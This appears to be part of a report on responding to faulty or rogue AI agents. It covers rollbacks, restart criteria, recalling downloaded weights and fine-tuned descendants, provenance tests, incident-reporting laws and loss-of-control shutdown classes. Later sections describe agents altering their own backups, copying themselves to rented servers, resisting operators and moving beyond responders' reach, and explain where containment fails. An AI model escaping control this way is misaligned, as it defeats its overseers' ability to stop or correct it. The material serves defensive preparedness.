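Without prepared remedies, agents had to work out their own repairs, and the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. The prevention rules also reduced repeat incidents. The code agent had 54 incidents in 100 tasks, 6 when it repeated the tasks with the new rules, and none the next time. But the tasks were the same each time, so this is only weak evidence that the rules prevent unfamiliar faults.

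AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent failed to finish 27 of them for other reasons. Checking made safe tasks take about 40% longer. The researchers wrote the main rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each hazard, which real responders wouldn't have. Rules written by a language model detected 85–96% of incidents, but some included impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. The experiments didn't cover faults that had spread to other agents.

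### How a rollback can make things worse

Rolling back to an earlier version can reopen a known security hole. If Thursday's release closed a hole but broke the payment tool, going back to Wednesday's release would reopen the hole. The insurer could apply the security fix to Wednesday's release, or switch off the vulnerable tool until a corrected release is ready. It should also keep a list of releases that must never run again.

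After a rollback, the old software may misread memory written by the new version. If the new version stores amounts in cents and the old one expects dollars, agents would read a $500 claim as $50,000. Operators can avoid this by labelling each record with its format and testing the old version on a copy of current data before they need to roll back. If a release changes the format in a way the old version can't read, staff should know before launch that they can't simply roll back.

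Backups can also contain the fault. Matsuoka warns that restoring a system may bring back a dormant instruction that entered it months earlier, and that rollback may fail entirely if the agents could alter their own backups. Restored agents may send payments twice if they repeat their unfinished work.

In a rollback attack, an attacker who controls the download server or the network offers an old release with a known security hole. Checking the signature isn't enough to prevent this, because the developer did sign that release.

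The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, uses signed lists of current releases to prevent attackers from passing off old releases as current. Every list has a version number and an expiry date. An installer stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one. The expiry date prevents an attacker from offering the same old list forever. Another signed file records which lists belong together, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.

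The operator can return to an old release by signing a new list that names it and has a higher number than any before it. A sub-agent that starts from a blank state has no record of the highest number, so the software that launches it should store that number. A restored agent should get a new identity. Responders need access to the signing keys during an emergency, but agents must not have it.

### When agents may start again

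Before restarting the agents, the operator needs a known-good baseline, meaning a set of versions, memory and permissions that it has reason to trust. The baseline should predate the earliest time the fault could have entered, or be rebuilt from trusted sources. A backup made before the alarm may already contain the fault. After a control incident there may be no known-good baseline, so the operator has to change the model, the agents' access or their containment before running the agents again.

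Responders should first recreate the conditions that caused the incident, using dummy tools, and check that the repaired agents behave properly. They should also replay ordinary claims to make sure the repair hasn't broken anything else. Because a fault can return through memory, they need to repeat these tests after the agents have been learning again for a while.

The agents can then return in stages. The insurer might start with ten agents that read claims and draft decisions but can't make payments. If the original fault appeared in one claim in 200, staff would need to check about 600 claims without finding it to be 95% confident that it no longer occurs at that rate. Ten agents handle that many in a day and a half. The insurer could then restore payments for those ten, under a low limit, and add more agents while watching for the same signs. A dormant fault could still remain, so monitoring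 should stay tighter than usual for some time.

The team that runs the agents shouldn't decide alone whether to restart them, since it is under the most pressure to resume. In July 2026, agents reached the internet again a day after OpenAI resumed its evaluations. At the insurer, the head of incident response could confirm that the cause is known and the tests have passed, and the head of claims could accept the remaining risk to customers. Either should be able to refuse, and both should sign a record of what responders repaired, what they couldn't check, and what result would lead them to stop the agents again. If the cause is still unknown, they could let the agents draft letters for staff to review, but not make payments.

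## What can be done about copies that other people hold?

A rollback works only on agents that the operator can reach, and many descendants belong to other people. Suppose the insurer has licensed its claims agent to 20 smaller insurers, which run it on their own servers. The insurer's model supplier also has thousands of other customers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train a new version.

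| Copy | What the original operator can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's agent on a hosted model | Replace or withdraw the model, refuse requests from an account | Clean the agent's memory, reverse its payments |
| Customer's fork of agent software | Publish a fix, warn known customers, revoke keys it issued | Install the fix |
| Downloaded weights and fine-tuned versions | Remove the official copy, publish a warning and a replacement | Stop anyone from running the old weights |
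| Copy running without permission | Revoke the copy's keys, alert the hosting company and the police | Count on the holder's cooperation |

### Customers' agents and customers' forks

Hosted models are the easiest case because the provider can replace the model for every customer at once. But the provider doesn't know what customers' agents did with the faulty answers, and customers don't know which answers were faulty. Suppose a fault affected 2% of the insurer's claims over ten days. Staff would have to recheck about 8,000 claims if the provider sent a list of the affected requests, and all 400,000 if it didn't.

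Until NIST clarifies how suppliers and customers should divide this work, the insurer's contract should require the provider to send a list of affected requests by a set deadline.

The original operator can publish a corrected release, but each holder of a fork has to install it. A smaller insurer that has rewritten the prompts and added a payment tool can't switch to the new release without losing those changes. Its programmers have to find and repair the faulty part in their own version, then test the repair. Automatic security alerts often miss forks because they look for packages by name, and a fork may contain the same code under a different name.

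A useful warning would therefore describe the fault as well as the release that contained it. The insurer could give the dates when the faulty code was in use, the fingerprints of the affected files and a test that shows whether a fork still has the fault. It should then ask all 20 licensees to confirm that they have run the test, as companies do in a product recall. If a licensee has passed the software on, only that licensee can forward the warning.

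### Why taking a model down does not recall it

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2. It took them down about a day later, saying it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights and soon reposted them from their own accounts, which the model's open licence allowed.

Removing a model from its official download page only stops new downloads from that page. A copy on someone's computer runs without contacting the developer, so the developer has no chance to block it. The programs that load model weights generally don't check whether the developer has withdrawn the model, whereas browsers can check whether an authority has revoked a website's certificate.

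Programs could check a model by comparing the fingerprint of its weights with a public list of withdrawn models. This would help people who don't know that their model is faulty. But fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so the list would need a separate entry for each descendant, and someone would have to find the descendants first.

### How many descendants an open model can have

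Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Alibaba reported in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family, one of the largest.

Such counts depend largely on what people declare. Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can name its parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of those models had no parent to document because their developers trained them from scratch, so the figure doesn't show how many descendants are undeclared.

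A model can also have several generations of descendants. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for all of a model's ancestors instead of only its parent, gives examples of models that people had fine-tuned three times in succession. If someone in the middle of such a chain doesn't declare the parent model, the original developer can't follow the links to later versions.

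### Testing whether one model descends from another

When nobody has declared that one model was derived from another, researchers can look for a link by comparing the two. Some methods need the suspect model's weights, while others need only its answers.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights remain close to its parent's. The tool samples the same positions in both models, so it reads only 100–300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. This takes about two minutes. In one check, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

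The main test used 15 real models whose origins their publishers had documented. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. These results are good, but the test was small. At a 95% confidence level, the tool could still miss up to about one descendant in five and wrongly match up to 2.8% of unrelated pairs.

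The tool can also take a merged model apart. Most merging methods produce weights that are close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the sampled numbers follow the same formula:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model, x₁ to xₙ are the samples from its possible parents, and each α is one parent's share. The tool finds the shares that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. A developer could use the tool to find merged models that contain a faulty parent, though a large share doesn't prove that the fault survived the merge.

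Weights don't help identify models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model can reproduce the original's mistakes, but it has different weights. Many companies also keep their models' weights private and offer the models only as online services.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, developed a test for models that can only be questioned from outside. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The original must choose the same wrong answer firmly, whatever the order of the options, and unrelated models must rarely choose it. The tester then puts the questions to the suspect model and calculates

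A = matching answers / (K × C)

where K is the number of questions and C is the number of orders in which the tester presents the options. With 40 questions and four orders, 150 matching answers would give a score of 150/160, or about 0.94.

In one illustration with 40 selected questions, a model fine-tuned from Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its parent on 39. An unrelated model agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. With 40 random questions, the fine-tuned model agreed on 32 and the unrelated one on 21, so the selected questions separated the two models much more clearly.

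Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma recognised 87.8% of related pairs when set to wrongly match 1% of unrelated ones. In a further 1,260 pairs, used to test different prompts and settings, it recognised 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-match rate. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to defeat the test. An owner who wanted to hide a model's origin might recognise the questions and change the answers.

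A false-match rate of 1% is low for settling a dispute about two models but high for searching all of Hugging Face. Suppose 1.7 million models have no stated parent and 10,000 of them descend from a faulty model. At the rates in the 770-pair test, Stemma would find about 8,800 of the 10,000. It would also flag about 17,000 unrelated models, so about two out of three matches would be wrong.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that is better suited to large searches, because the tester can set a limit on the rate of false matches and prove that the test stays within it. Developers shuffle their training examples, and a model retains more of the examples from late in training than from early on. If a suspect model shows traces of the original model's random training order, chance is an unlikely explanation. With a limit of one false match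 in a million, a search of 1.7 million models would produce about two false matches. With a stricter limit, the test would probably miss more real descendants. The tester also needs to know the order of the original training data.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that the tester is usually the owner of the original model. In a recall, the company with the most information may therefore also have a commercial interest in the result. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parts of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

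Because a false accusation can do serious damage, modelDNA reports a match only if it calculates a probability of at least 90%. A developer warning people about a fault could use a lower threshold, since a mistaken warning wastes only a few minutes of the recipient's time. Before asking Hugging Face to remove someone's model, the developer should have much stronger evidence, ideally from two different kinds of test.

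### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit recall duty. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it or taking it out of service there. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system.

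The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for these duties to start. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed new start dates of 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as pricing health insurance, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. On that timetable, no company yet has to recall an agent under the high-risk rules. The insurer's agents might never be covered, because processing car insurance claims isn't on the list.

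If a customer substantially modifies a high-risk system, the customer becomes its provider and takes over the duties for that version. The original provider must cooperate but no longer has to recall it. A smaller insurer that had substantially modified a high-risk agent would therefore have to recall its own fork, even if the fault came from the original.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including those that most agents run on. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. Someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very little fine-tuning uses nearly that much, so most fine-tuned versions have no provider of their own that the Commission could ask to withdraw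 them.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents. Most follow a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), which compares several countries' rules, lists the code's shortest deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day limit covers cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself.

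The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products, including downloadable software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident, or of a vulnerability that attackers are already using, and a fuller report within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. A poisoned release of a commercial agent program would probably qualify, but an update that only made agents overpay claims would not. The Act's duty to withdraw or recall products begins on 11 December 2027.

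California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't require anyone to recall a model.

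SB 53 is weak on stolen copies because it counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then, the thief may have passed the weights to others. A company that follows the EU code has to report the theft even if no one is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

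| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline | Are descendants covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Immediately, from December 2027 or August 2028 on the new timetable | A substantially modified version becomes the modifier's responsibility |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider | For withdrawal or recall, whatever the Commission sets. For reports under the code, two days in the most urgent cases | Rarely, because few fine-tuned versions have a provider of their own |
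| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a report | Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it becomes its manufacturer |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No duty to find or recall them |

These laws place duties on whoever supplied a product, and modifying the product often moves those duties to someone else. That is fair to the original developer, who can't test every change that customers make. But a person who fine-tuned a model at home may not know about the fault, and none of these laws requires the original developer to search for undeclared descendants.

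### Telling the people affected

The US agencies' October guidance is voluntary, but its advice on informing affected parties, the government and the public covers incidents that these laws leave out. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents and send information, and to decide in advance how to score an incident's severity.

The channel for incoming reports could save days when two companies are investigating the same incident without knowing it, as in July 2026. A garage that receives strange emails from one of the insurer's agents needs an address where someone who can stop the agent will read its complaint. The insurer shouldn't use another agent of the same type to answer messages sent there.

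In an opinion piece of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because victims can't use voluntary advice to demand anything, such as the execution traces that Hugging Face requested from OpenAI. However, one practice in the guidance is about coordinating with victims.

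A regulator wants to know how serious the incident is and whether it is over, but a victim such as the garage needs to know which messages were false, whether the agent shared the garage's bank details and whether the garage has to return any money. It needs this quickly, even if the insurer doesn't yet know the cause, because it could act on false information in the meantime. The insurer could first send a short notice with the dates, the affected systems and a contact, and send details later.

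Public notice is the only way to reach people the operator can't identify, including most holders of downloaded weights. It can also help attackers, because a description of a flaw shows them what to look for in unrepaired copies. Security teams therefore usually warn known holders first, release a fix, and publish the details later. Delaying the details achieves less with open weights, because the developer doesn't know most of the holders and many will never install the fix.

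### Copies running without permission

Someone may steal an agent or its weights and run them on a rented server, or an agent may copy itself there. The operator can revoke every key the copy holds and send evidence to the company that owns the server, which can shut the server down. This should work if the copy is in one known place and the company answers quickly. If there are many copies in several countries, the operator needs help from governments.

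*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, focuses on who should prepare for such an emergency. It recommends that AI developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a model. It also recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources, consider compulsory incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

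*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* deals with what to shut down. It lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity as the five things that an AI system operating worldwide would need. It sorts responses into three classes by how disruptive they would be.

| Class | What responders would shut down | Who would probably have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | The developer or the data centre's owner |
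| 1 | Cloud regions, parts of the network, robots | National authorities, often in several countries |
| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure | The highest level of government |

The July 2026 incident would be Class 0 at most, since the two companies ended it without disrupting anyone else's infrastructure. Class 2 measures could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people, so the paper reserves them for an imminent threat to human control as a whole.

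The paper also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If agents fall into a harmful pattern by accident, as when trading programs set off a market crash, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them until people find the cause. If a system is working against its operators, the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps. Responders would keep each step in place until they verified that the threat was gone, because a hidden copy could otherwise restart as soon as they restored the network.

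The response to a stolen or self-copied agent matters most at the beginning. The paper describes a short period when an escaped system still depends on computers that responders can identify. Later, copies might be spread across cloud services and people's own devices. Class 1 measures work only if authorities can reach the machines involved, but according to the paper, a capable system might have moved to machines they can't easily reach.

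Both works cover preparation, but they differ on how much is already possible. Somani and colleagues find that there is no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and that firewalls and malware scanners are essential but may not be enough. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant resources before anyone notices. The later paper gives more specific measures but leaves out detection and verification, so an official couldn't use it to decide when to apply those measures.

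Much of the later paper's plan is untested. It suggests a program that hunts down rogue AI and software that competes with it for computing power, but calls both hypothetical. It also cites earlier work showing that a complete shutdown of the global network would be particularly difficult. Circuit-breakers have a better record, as stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already use them. But those systems have known limits and a single authority that can reset them, while copies of an agent on strangers' computers have neither.

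China has added AI incidents to its existing emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and guidelines from September 2025 define four levels of severity for incidents at generative AI services. This settles some questions about who is in charge, though Zhang, Kodama and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped.

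The small measures in Class 0 are the most likely to work soon. An AI developer could agree now with the large cloud companies on an emergency contact, what evidence the companies would need to shut down a server, and how quickly they would do it. The developer and the companies could also practise with a harmless program that copies itself to several accounts, and time how long it takes to remove every copy.
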